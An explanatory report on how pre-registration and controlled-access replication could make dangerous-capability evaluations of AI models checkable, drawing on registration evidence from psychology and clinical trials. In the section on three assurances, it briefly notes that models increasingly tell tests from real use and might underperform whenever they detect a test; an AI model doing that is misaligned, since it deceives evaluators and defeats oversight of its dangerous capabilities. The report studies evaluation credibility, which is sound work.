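# Pre-registration and controlled-access replication for hazardous AI evaluations

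## Why results of hazardous AI evaluations are hard to check

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Leading AI companies have committed to running such tests regularly. They publish results in a model report (also called a system card or model card) released with a new model. Outsiders struggle to check those results because they need to know how the testers brought out the model's best performance, which an attacker would also like to know. Two practices from other sciences might help. In pre-registration, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analysis in a time-stamped document before they know the results. In controlled-access replication, vetted people see the confidential materials under agreed security rules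 and repeat the test.

### The tests and the decisions that rest on them

Evaluators' main tests include question benchmarks, agent tasks and expert red-teaming, all of which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The simplest is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions in a field such as virology. A program marks the answers against a key, or a second AI model marks open-ended answers using criteria written by experts. Benchmarks can test a wide range of knowledge in a few days, but they don't reflect how people use models, and the Institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. In an agent task, the model uses software tools to work through a job of many steps by itself, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe what the model knows and how well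 its safeguards hold.

Uplift studies, which are experiments comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model, come closest to what people are worried about. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the assisted group's performance by the unassisted group's. A ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with the model as with search engines and other ordinary tools. If the unassisted group cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which the paper proposes treating as a separate warning flag. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes called proxy tasks.

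SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses models for biological risk, combined several of these forms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. It had access to two unreleased versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on a 322-question virology benchmark, higher than any human expert who had taken it (experts often answer only part of such a test). SecureBio also ran agent tasks, and three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. A week is too short for an uplift study. On one set of agent tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little, because a refusal lowers the score without showing whether the model could have done the task.

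*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a developer uses evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. The developer identifies ways the model might cause harm, designs proxy tasks for them, and tries to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or deals with the risk first. If it fails, the developer can release it, assuming that a model probably lacks the dangerous ability if testers could not get it to do the proxy tasks.

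Some evaluators set a rule-out threshold beforehand, the result at or below which they will say that the model lacks the capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill, while a model that scores 60% or more needs further testing. Failure to rule out a capability can affect how a model is released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

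### Elicitation

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computation to bring out a model's best performance. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards, or build software that lets it search the web and manage files. The AI Security Institute does all of this and still says it is far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

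McCaslin and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which single elicitation techniques lifted a model's benchmark results to rival those of much larger models. The test format also affects scores. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology benchmark, the same as the older o1, using an easier version in which the model picks one right answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that when SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes more generally that changing the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling changes the score even when the model stays the same.

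Most errors in these evaluations understate a model's ability. Testers can overstate it if they tune their prompts on the questions they later score, but they can avoid this by keeping the two sets of questions separate. Weak elicitation is harder to fix, and it always makes the model look less capable than it is. A low score can therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the ability, and a reader without the elicitation details cannot tell which.

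Those details are also an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which reflects the views of the industry body's member developers, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into what to publish, what to share among trusted experts and what to keep private. It puts elicitation methods in the second group because they help others reproduce a result but might also help malicious users. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

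Experts disagree about how much developers should publish about their elicitation methods. The Frontier Model Forum records that many experts wanted the methods made public, and it accepts that developers might publish the hours they spent or the general kinds of tool they used. Some argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is then less to hide. This argument has some merit, but it is close to circular, because publishing is safe if the claim is true, and readers want the details to find out whether it is true. A method that falls just short on this year's model may also work on the next one.

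### Why outsiders cannot simply repeat the work

In most sciences, researchers publish their methods so that others can check their results by reproduction or replication. Reproduction means re-running the analysis on the original data, which catches calculation errors and some selective reporting. Replication means repeating the test and collecting new data, which can also catch a badly run experiment or a fluke.

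Hazardous AI evaluations are hard to reproduce and to replicate. Reproduction requires the original data, which include the model's answers to hazardous questions. Replication requires access to the model, and the public version is often inadequate. The AI Security Institute considers it important that evaluators can use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, turn off safeguards, and fine-tune the model. Ordinary customers of leading commercial models have none of this access.

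The test questions are often private too, because some are hazardous and others would lose their value if they were published and ended up in the training data of later models. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* describes keeping a reserve of tasks that are shared with no outside body, withholding the answers to other private tests from the firms whose models are assessed, and reporting only summary statistics so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks. These precautions also keep the test from third parties who want to repeat it.

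Time is also a problem, because a careful replication that takes half a year may settle a question about a model that few people still use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. They note that developers release models every few weeks or months, while papers take far longer. Only 18.4% of the full texts they examined gave the date of testing. Their audit did not cover dangerous-capability evaluations, but the same problem applies to them. SecureBio, for example, has already moved on from GPT-5.5 to a pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

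### What developers leave out of model reports

These obstacles would justify leaving out some information, but McCaslin and colleagues found that developers leave out more than that. They report that developers frequently omit basic details of method, often present results from their own tests with little documentation, and sometimes alter published benchmarks substantially without clearly explaining the changes. They also found that some developers reported results only for versions with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone breaks the safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar complaint about red-teaming, where the public often gets a brief summary that leaves little or no chance of reproducing the work.

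The follow-up by Reed and colleagues tested this on three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they summarise, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have held back elicitation details because these could help attackers or had commercial value.

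That explanation is only partial. The scoring rules gave credit for details withheld as sensitive if the developer supplied an attestation, a signed public statement by an independent party that had examined the confidential material. A developer could therefore have kept every prompt secret and still passed. It could also have stated what results would have changed its conclusion without revealing anything hazardous. The sample of three reports is small and now old, though they were among the most detailed of their time, and Reed and colleagues thought the general trend was towards more detail. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very full report might not allow replication when the model, the surrounding software or the test is private.

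### Fixing the plan first

Pre-registration addresses a different part of the problem. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) describes it as creating a public, time-stamped, unalterable document that sets out the design or analysis before the work begins. Researchers may still explore their data freely, but they must label those analyses as exploratory.

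A registered report goes further and brings in the journal:

1. At Stage 1 the authors submit their introduction, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers criticise the plan while there is still time to change it, and the authors revise.
2. Once everyone is satisfied, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish whatever the results turn out to be.
3. The authors collect the data, or analyse data that already exist.
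4. At Stage 2 they add the results and discussion. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan competently and reported any departures openly. They cannot reject the paper for a null result or demand a new design.

The AI Security Institute already does what it calls preregistration. Before it gets access to a model, its staff write, review and approve the methods, elicitation guidelines, scoring rules and a draft of the report. They work out the final prompts and settings later, while working with the model. This seems hard to avoid, but it means the plan leaves open the choices that can most easily produce a low score.

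### Who wants which result

Psychologists invented registered reports because their journals published mostly positive results. Syed and Frankenhuis cite a 1959 count in which 97% of articles in four psychology journals reported statistically significant support for their main hypotheses. Journals prefer positive results and researchers' careers depend on publishing, so researchers have reason to look for positive results. People who run medical trials have a similar motive, since they usually hope the treatment works.

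A developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities usually hopes not to find them. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of AI reliability and security research notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities in order to meet regulatory standards. Every study contains researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in design, analysis and reporting that someone can adjust, knowingly or not, until a wanted result appears. A psychologist who wants a positive result has to do something extra, such as trying another analysis or dropping a condition, whereas a developer can get a low score by doing less, even in good faith, such as by using a stock prompt to meet a launch date.

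Vaccaro and colleagues argue that statistical practice should reverse its usual priority and guard more against missed dangers than false alarms, because overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. Results aren't always biased towards low scores. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not show that their models were harmless, and an outside evaluator whose funders worry about AI may lean towards alarm. But firms have distorted safety evidence before when a clean result was worth a lot of money. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's handling of the heart risks of its drug Vioxx.

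### Three different assurances

Someone reading a low score may want to know whether the developer picked it from among several results, whether the testers ran the test well, or whether the test measures real danger. People tend to use the word "credible" for all three, but a remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

Pre-registration is a natural way to address selective testing and reporting. The developer may have run other tests without reporting them, or tested a version that differs from the one on sale. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to disclose both. Outsiders can compare a dated plan with the published results if they can see the plan, but a plan full of sensitive details would have to stay with a trusted third party.

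Pre-registration doesn't ensure that a test is good, since a developer can register a weak test and carry it out faithfully. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a good test depends on adequate elicitation, which someone competent has to review or redo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that secure facilities can give outsiders deeper access, but also a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place. Even with access, replication may not correct a misleading score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, an honest second team may get the same score as the first.

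Real danger is the hardest of the three to check. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a proxy task rules out a dangerous ability only if anyone with that ability could also do the proxy task. That inference fails if there is an unforeseen way to cause the same harm without being able to do the proxy task. Replication doesn't help when the proxy is irrelevant, because it only repeats the same test. Stage 1 review of the plan might help a little, because an expert could object to the proxy before anyone spends money on it.

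Evidence on selection comes mainly from psychology and medicine, where researchers have compared registered with unregistered studies and audited whether authors kept to their plans. The statistics need reworking for hazardous AI evaluations, where a low score is the reassuring result. Other sources include biology trials of AI assistance with registered plans and new reporting standards for AI evaluations. Evidence on checking results under secrecy includes two disputes over withheld details in biology; the work of vetted outsiders in chemistry, nuclear weapons and economics; technical methods for proving a claim without revealing its contents; and the access that outside evaluators of AI models now get.

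## Comparisons of registered and unregistered studies in psychology

Psychologists have tried to find out whether pre-registration works by comparing how often registered and unregistered studies report positive results. A result is positive if it supports the researchers' hypothesis. This usually means it is statistically significant, so that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time. Researchers can inflate the number of positive results by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked (p-hacking), or by writing the hypothesis after seeing the data. A plan fixed in advance should make both harder, so registered studies should report fewer positive results, and in most comparisons they do. The difference is large for registered reports, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. It is smaller for studies that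 only posted a time-stamped plan, and one careful comparison found no difference for these studies.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but only 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study gave a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

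Half the papers were not necessarily wrong, because a replication can fail if it is badly designed or differs from the original in a way that matters. The success rate also ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 definitions of success was used. Some shrinkage is expected when a project repeats only positive results. But about 90% of all the results in a subsample of 200 papers were significant, which is hard to reconcile with how the claims did when they were tested again.

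### The four main comparisons

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found the widest gap. They compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers, randomly sampled from a search for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". In the ordinary papers 96% of these hypotheses were supported, against 44% in the registered reports. They cautiously suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives in the registered reports plausibly explain part of the gap.

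Two other teams put registered reports and plain pre-registrations in the same group. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) drew ten papers from each of 90 psychology journals and coded the first result that bore on the main research question. Results were positive in 64% of registered studies and 79% of unregistered ones, and the median effect was less than half as large in the registered studies (0.16 against 0.36). Toth and colleagues (2021) matched their samples more closely, taking unregistered studies from the same papers or journal issues as the registered ones. They counted every formally stated hypothesis and found positive results for 48% in registered studies and 66% in unregistered ones. Researchers also specified in advance when they would stop collecting data in 43% of the registered studies, against 2% of the unregistered ones, which prevents them from adding participants until the result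 becomes significant.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compares 193 pre-registered studies with unregistered ones. It excludes registered reports, which makes it the cleanest test of a time-stamped plan on its own. The registered studies had all been published and had earned either a journal's pre-registration badge or a $1,000 prize for publishing a pre-registered study. Each was paired with an unregistered paper from the same year that had many of the same references. Results were positive in 69% of cases in the registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. Average effects were a little smaller in the registered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but chance could easily explain the difference.

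One comparison found that registered studies were better planned. Of the registered studies, 55% reported a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, compared with 23% of the unregistered studies. The median sample size was 216 participants for registered studies and 116 for unregistered ones.

### Newer comparisons and neighbouring fields

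Only three of the journals in Scheel's data supplied both kinds of paper, so the difference between 96% and 44% might partly reflect stricter journals. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, addressed this by matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. It also counted all the hypotheses in a paper instead of just the first. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report were fully or partially supported, compared with 78% in an ordinary paper. With better matching and a different count, the gap shrank from 52 points to 32, which is still large. The coders knew which papers were registered reports, and O'Mahony did not pre-register the comparison because the coding rules had to change during the work.

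Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, which was itself a registered report. They found only ten registered reports with a hypothesis and compared them with 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. The positive rate across all hypotheses was 54% in registered reports and 79% in ordinary articles. For first hypotheses, the rates were 70% and 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scheel and colleagues had worried that researchers put their successful hypothesis first in ordinary papers, which would exaggerate the gap. Here the gap was narrower for first hypotheses, but ten registered reports are too few to draw much from that.

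*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of the same field, looked at pre-registration in general. It covered 2,006 articles from 19 sports science journals. Few of the articles are likely to have been registered reports, because the format is still rare in the field. Hypotheses were fully supported in 45% of the registered studies and 56% of the unregistered ones. Bennett and colleagues call the effect negligible, but that seems to understate it a little, since clear failures were nearly twice as common in the registered studies (28% against 15%).

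*Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) covers 515 studies on how brain measurements relate to personality and symptoms, 26 of which were pre-registered. Of the pre-registered studies, 81% found at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the others.

The lowest rates of supported hypotheses come from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Since 2012, a unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a registry for these experiments that is stricter than most. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. They then post the plan publicly, and researchers cannot change or withdraw it once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared 38 of these studies with 71 unregistered papers from the same journals. The registered studies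 supported 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 47% in the unregistered papers. Watt helped set up the registry. Of its 53 confirmatory studies, 13 had not returned results or had stopped early. An older scheme at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which worked much like registered reports and ran from 1976 to 1992, shows a similar pattern.

| Comparison | Field | What counted as registered | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
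|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Akker and colleagues | Psychology | Time-stamped plan only | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Sports science | Any pre-registration | 45% | 56% |
| Wacker and colleagues | Brain and personality | Any pre-registration | 81% | 97% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Psychology | Plans and registered reports | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Psychology | Plans and registered reports | 48% | 66% |
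| Scheel and colleagues | Psychology | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | Psychology and health | Registered reports | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Sport and exercise | Registered reports | 54% | 79% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Parapsychology | Plans reviewed by a registry | 16% | 47% |
| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | Parapsychology | Early registered reports | 8% | 28% |

### Why the studies disagree

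The gaps are mostly wider in the lower half of the table, where someone reviewed the plan. One likely reason is that time-stamping a plan doesn't ensure that the results are published. A psychologist who posts a plan and finds no effect may not write it up, or a journal may reject the paper. A comparison of published papers then misses the study. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a search by the psychologist Peter Clayson and colleagues for registered studies that used EEG, a way of recording the brain's electrical activity. They found 385, of which only 92 had so far led to a published paper. Some of the rest are presumably unfinished, but probably not all.

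Registered reports close that gap because the journal has already promised to publish. They also give researchers less freedom to depart from their plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can make only minor changes after acceptance, and an editor has to approve them.

The Edinburgh registry reviews studies without promising journal publication, and there is still a large gap between registered and unregistered studies. Wiseman and Watt take this as a sign that registries work when they involve real scrutiny and nobody can hide a study afterwards. They may be right, but the registry also posts results on its own site, so null results can be made public even if no journal accepts them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the review from the effect of having that outlet.

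Part of the disagreement comes from how each team selected and counted results. The rate for unregistered psychology papers runs from 66% to 96% in the table, even though the teams sampled roughly the same literature. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive and looked only at the first hypothesis, which is often the one the paper is built around. For registered papers, Van den Akker and colleagues took the first result that matched each registered hypothesis. Unregistered papers had no such list of hypotheses, so they counted every result except checks and exploratory tests. They think that including minor results lowered their figure for unregistered papers. If so, their method could have hidden a real gap between the two groups.

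Among the registered studies that Schäfer and Schwarz examined, average effect sizes were similar for registered reports (0.18) and plain pre-registrations (0.22). Taken together, though, the evidence suggests that plain pre-registration has a small effect on results, perhaps very small, and that registered reports have a much larger one. Pick, Takola and colleagues looked across disciplines in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* and similarly found mixed evidence for plain pre-registration and much clearer evidence for registered reports.

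### Who chooses to register

None of these teams randomly assigned studies to be registered. Researchers chose whether to register, so those who did may differ from those who didn't.

Researchers may pick different hypotheses for registered reports. A registered report protects its authors if the result is null, which makes it attractive for testing ideas they doubt, and those ideas are more likely to fail however they are published. O'Mahony raises this as a limit on the thesis's findings. Registered reports also include many replications, often of findings that people had started to distrust. Replications can't explain the whole difference, because Scheel's figure for registered reports stayed between 43% and 50% whether or not they were counted.

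Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that researchers who pre-register may be more junior or more conscientious than those who don't. A conscientious researcher might have reported a null result even without pre-registering, so some of the difference between registered and unregistered studies may be due to the researchers' habits rather than to pre-registration.

A randomised trial would settle much of this, and *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek et al., 2022) sets one out for the US National Science Foundation. Until a trial like it has results, the size of the gap in any of these comparisons is a poor guide to how much registration itself achieved. The comparison between the two kinds of registration has the same problem, because researchers with the riskiest ideas have the most to gain from guaranteed publication.

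### What fewer positive results can show

Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses in a field is true, and that a study's power is its chance of detecting a true effect. If everyone reports honestly and uses the usual 5% threshold, then

share of positive results = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

Bennett and colleagues point out that studies commonly aim for 80% power, at which researchers who tested only true hypotheses would still get positive results just 80% of the time. Getting positive results 96% of the time would require almost perfect foresight and almost perfect experiments, so something must be filtering the results.

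A low rate of positive results is much harder to interpret. Scheel's 44% fits a field where about half the hypotheses are true and studies have 80% power, but it fits equally well if 87% of the hypotheses are true and studies have 50% power. Careless experiments with noisy measurements produce many null results, and counting positive results doesn't distinguish these experiments from good ones. The lower rates are therefore good evidence that registered reports filter results less, but only indirect evidence that their conclusions are true.

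Parapsychology is a useful case because most scientists would agree that psychic abilities do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of honest tests should come out positive by chance. The Edinburgh registry's 16% is still three times that, but it is much closer than the 47% in unregistered papers, which suggests that registration (or something that goes with it) moved the results towards the truth. Wiseman and Watt note that a registered experiment can still have other faults, such as poor randomisation or ordinary sensory cues that give the answer away.

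Another way to assess the quality of the work is to have researchers rate it. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly addresses the worry that more conscientious researchers choose registered reports. The other half covered similar topics in the same journals. The raters judged the methods before they read the results, and according to *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* they did not know which papers were registered reports.

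Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. They were slight for novelty and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and on those two criteria the results are also consistent with ordinary papers being slightly better. The Center isn't neutral, since it promotes registered reports and its staff helped to lead the study. Still, these ratings are evidence against the idea that registered reports get more null results because their experiments are worse.

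### Plans that authors did not follow

Registering a plan only restrains researchers who stick to it, and many don't. Bennett and colleagues checked 134 registered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 80 of them, the registration contained no hypothesis, and in another 13 it contained a different one. They also found 12 papers that omitted a registered hypothesis, and in seven of those the data had not supported it.

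Registered psychology studies also often depart from their plans. Bennett and colleagues cite an examination of 459 registered psychology studies in which 52% omitted hypotheses that they had registered and 57% added new ones. In Clayson's EEG sample, which included registered reports, only 15 of the 92 published papers followed their plan completely, and the average paper matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks this happens because busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, not because of fraud.

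That is probably true of most cases, and some changes improve a study. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their plan when they realised that registered predictions of no effect would make their comparison unfair. Because they disclosed the change and reported the result both ways, readers can see that the change made little difference to the result, which they could not check if it had been undisclosed.

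Vague plans make the problem worse because they rule out so little that researchers can hardly depart from them. O'Mahony cites a study in which coders tried to count the hypotheses in pre-registrations and agreed as little as 14% of the time. Pick and colleagues report that in economics, p-hacking was absent only when researchers had registered a specific analysis plan. Auditors also find departures from registered plans in clinical trials, where registration is much older.

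The pre-registration label can also make results seem more credible even when they were not part of the registered plan. Of the 26 pre-registered brain studies that Wacker and colleagues found, 21 reported a significant association, but only 12 reported one that they had registered. In fifteen, the researchers had already collected at least some of their data when they registered.

Peer reviewers could catch much of this by comparing the plan with the paper, but they seldom seem to. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of 201 pre-registered articles in the PLOS journals, which publish their reviews. In that study, 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration, and 10% discussed how it related to the finished paper.

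### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", a paper by Protzko and colleagues that was later retracted. Some of the people who had done most to promote pre-registration worked on it, including the executive director of the Center for Open Science. UC Santa Barbara announced that four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings with the best available practices, including pre-registration and large samples. A news report, *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, gives the main result as 86% replicability, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses.

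In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer use the project's registered plans to show that the researchers originally set out to study a supposed "decline effect", in which investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker the next time someone looks. The data did not support that hypothesis. The published article in effect switched outcomes, moving most of the decline-effect material to a supplement and focusing on replicability. It stated that its measures and analyses of replicability were pre-registered, but they were not.

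The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the journal's notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The journal objected to the missing pre-registration, to outcome measures chosen "with knowledge of the data", and to incomplete reporting. Jessica also looked for the pilot study registrations that the paper claimed existed and found only a handful. Before publication, two peer reviewers had complained about missing details on the pilots.

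The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings are false or that pre-registration is useless. Commenters on Jessica's post pointed out that many published papers have similar faults and never attract this much attention. But the authors knew more about pre-registration than almost anyone, and the paper still passed peer review with a false statement about its own plan. Two outsiders who had access to the files and were willing to spend a lot of time on them caught it.

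### What carries over to AI evaluations

Review before data collection, combined with a commitment to publish, seems to have more effect than a time-stamped plan alone. An evaluator who only deposits a dated plan for a dangerous-capability evaluation should expect roughly what psychologists got from plain pre-registration: somewhat better planning, larger samples, and perhaps little change in which results are published. The larger samples would be useful because a small uplift study can easily miss a real effect.

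The UK AI Security Institute already reviews its plans internally, which goes further than only time-stamping them. To get closer to a registered report, an evaluator would also need outside reviewers who could object to a weak elicitation plan, and the developer's commitment to release the result of every registered test. The plan would have to be specific enough for someone to notice a departure from it, and good templates would help with that.

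In hazardous AI evaluations, though, the promise to publish would serve a different purpose, because a developer is more likely to want to withhold an alarming result than a null one. None of the comparisons in the table measures how well the promise prevents alarming results from being withheld.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer could compare the Protzko paper with its plan because the plan was on a public website. Critics like them cannot do this if a trusted third party holds the registration under seal, and the PLOS figures suggest that reviewers won't do it unless someone makes it their job. The third party would have to make the comparison itself and publish a list of the departures in terms general enough to be safe.

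## Before-and-after studies and audits of clinical trial registration

Psychologists can choose whether to register a study, so differences between registered and unregistered work may partly reflect who chose to register. In medicine, journal editors and lawmakers made registration compulsory for many trials, so researchers can compare trials from before and after the change. They can also audit published papers against a public archive of plans. Large US heart trials reported far fewer successes once registration began, although other things changed at the same time. The audits, which are easier to interpret, show that the primary outcome (the main measure a trial sets out to test) differs between the plan and the paper in about a third of trials, with little sign of improvement.

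### How registration became compulsory

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, grew out of a 1997 law, according to the National Law Review, and opened in 2000. Researchers gained a stronger reason to use it in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before the first patient enrols a condition of publication. Thousands of journals now say they follow this rule. The World Health Organization set out what a complete entry must contain, including the sample size, the primary outcomes and the main secondary outcomes.

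Legal duties came later, under a 2007 US law and a detailed 2016 rule that *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises. Sponsors of covered trials must register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date. The law is looser than the editors' rule because a sponsor can register a trial up to three weeks after enrolment begins.

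Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024 fell outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exemptions include observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase 1 drug trials.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known before-and-after comparison is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin searched for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, and found 55 with published results. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later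 trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators in the earlier period could measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever came out best. Even honest investigators will usually find a positive result if they measure enough outcomes. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If their investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier 57%. This shows that switching outcomes could have produced the earlier success rate, but it doesn't establish that investigators switched them.

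Some other explanations for the decline in successful trials do not fit the evidence. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made success more likely. Null results also did not go unpublished on any large scale before 2000, because the Institute's largest trials are nearly always published.

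Better background care is a more serious alternative explanation, and Kaplan and Irvin concede that it could explain some of the decline. If patients already get good treatment, a new drug has less room to help them. Kaplan and Irvin count it as evidence against this explanation that trials with active comparators and trials with placebos gave similar results, but patients on placebo in 2005 also received that year's ordinary care.

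The treatments may also have changed. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because nearly all of the drugs had already been studied and had US approval. However, approval for one use is weak evidence that a drug works for another, and one of the later trials tested azithromycin, an antibiotic, against heart disease. The earlier group includes trials of beta-blockers after heart attacks and of clot-dissolving drugs, both of which became standard treatments, so some of the benefits that were easiest to find may already have been found by 2000. Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, and none showed a benefit. Leaving them out only raises the later success rate to 2 in 17, so they can't account for much of the fall.

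The outcomes also changed. Nearly all the later trials measured deaths or events such as heart attacks, whereas about half of the earlier ones measured something easier to change, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Even among trials that measured deaths or events, the earlier ones showed a benefit more often. By a rough count from the paper's trial lists, about 7 of 14 did so before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

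A bigger problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its registry entry predated its publication. By their own list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so many of these trials were probably registered years after they began. Something else must have helped hold the investigators to their plans. One candidate is the Institute, which was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. A funder that knows the plan and doesn't need the drug to succeed may restrain investigators as much as a public registry does.

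Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show what caused the fall. The decline is too large to be due to chance, but because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

### How often papers depart from the plan

Audits avoid this problem because they compare each trial with its own plan. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 89 audits, almost all from clinical research. Seventy of them checked primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies, and the pooled estimate is that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy. For secondary outcomes, the range is 50% to 75%. In one example, researchers registered sharpness of vision at six months as an outcome but published the share of participants who had become short-sighted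 after three years.

The audits' results vary a lot, and the result of another audit of the same kind could be expected to fall anywhere from 10% to 68%. The year of the audit made no detectable difference.

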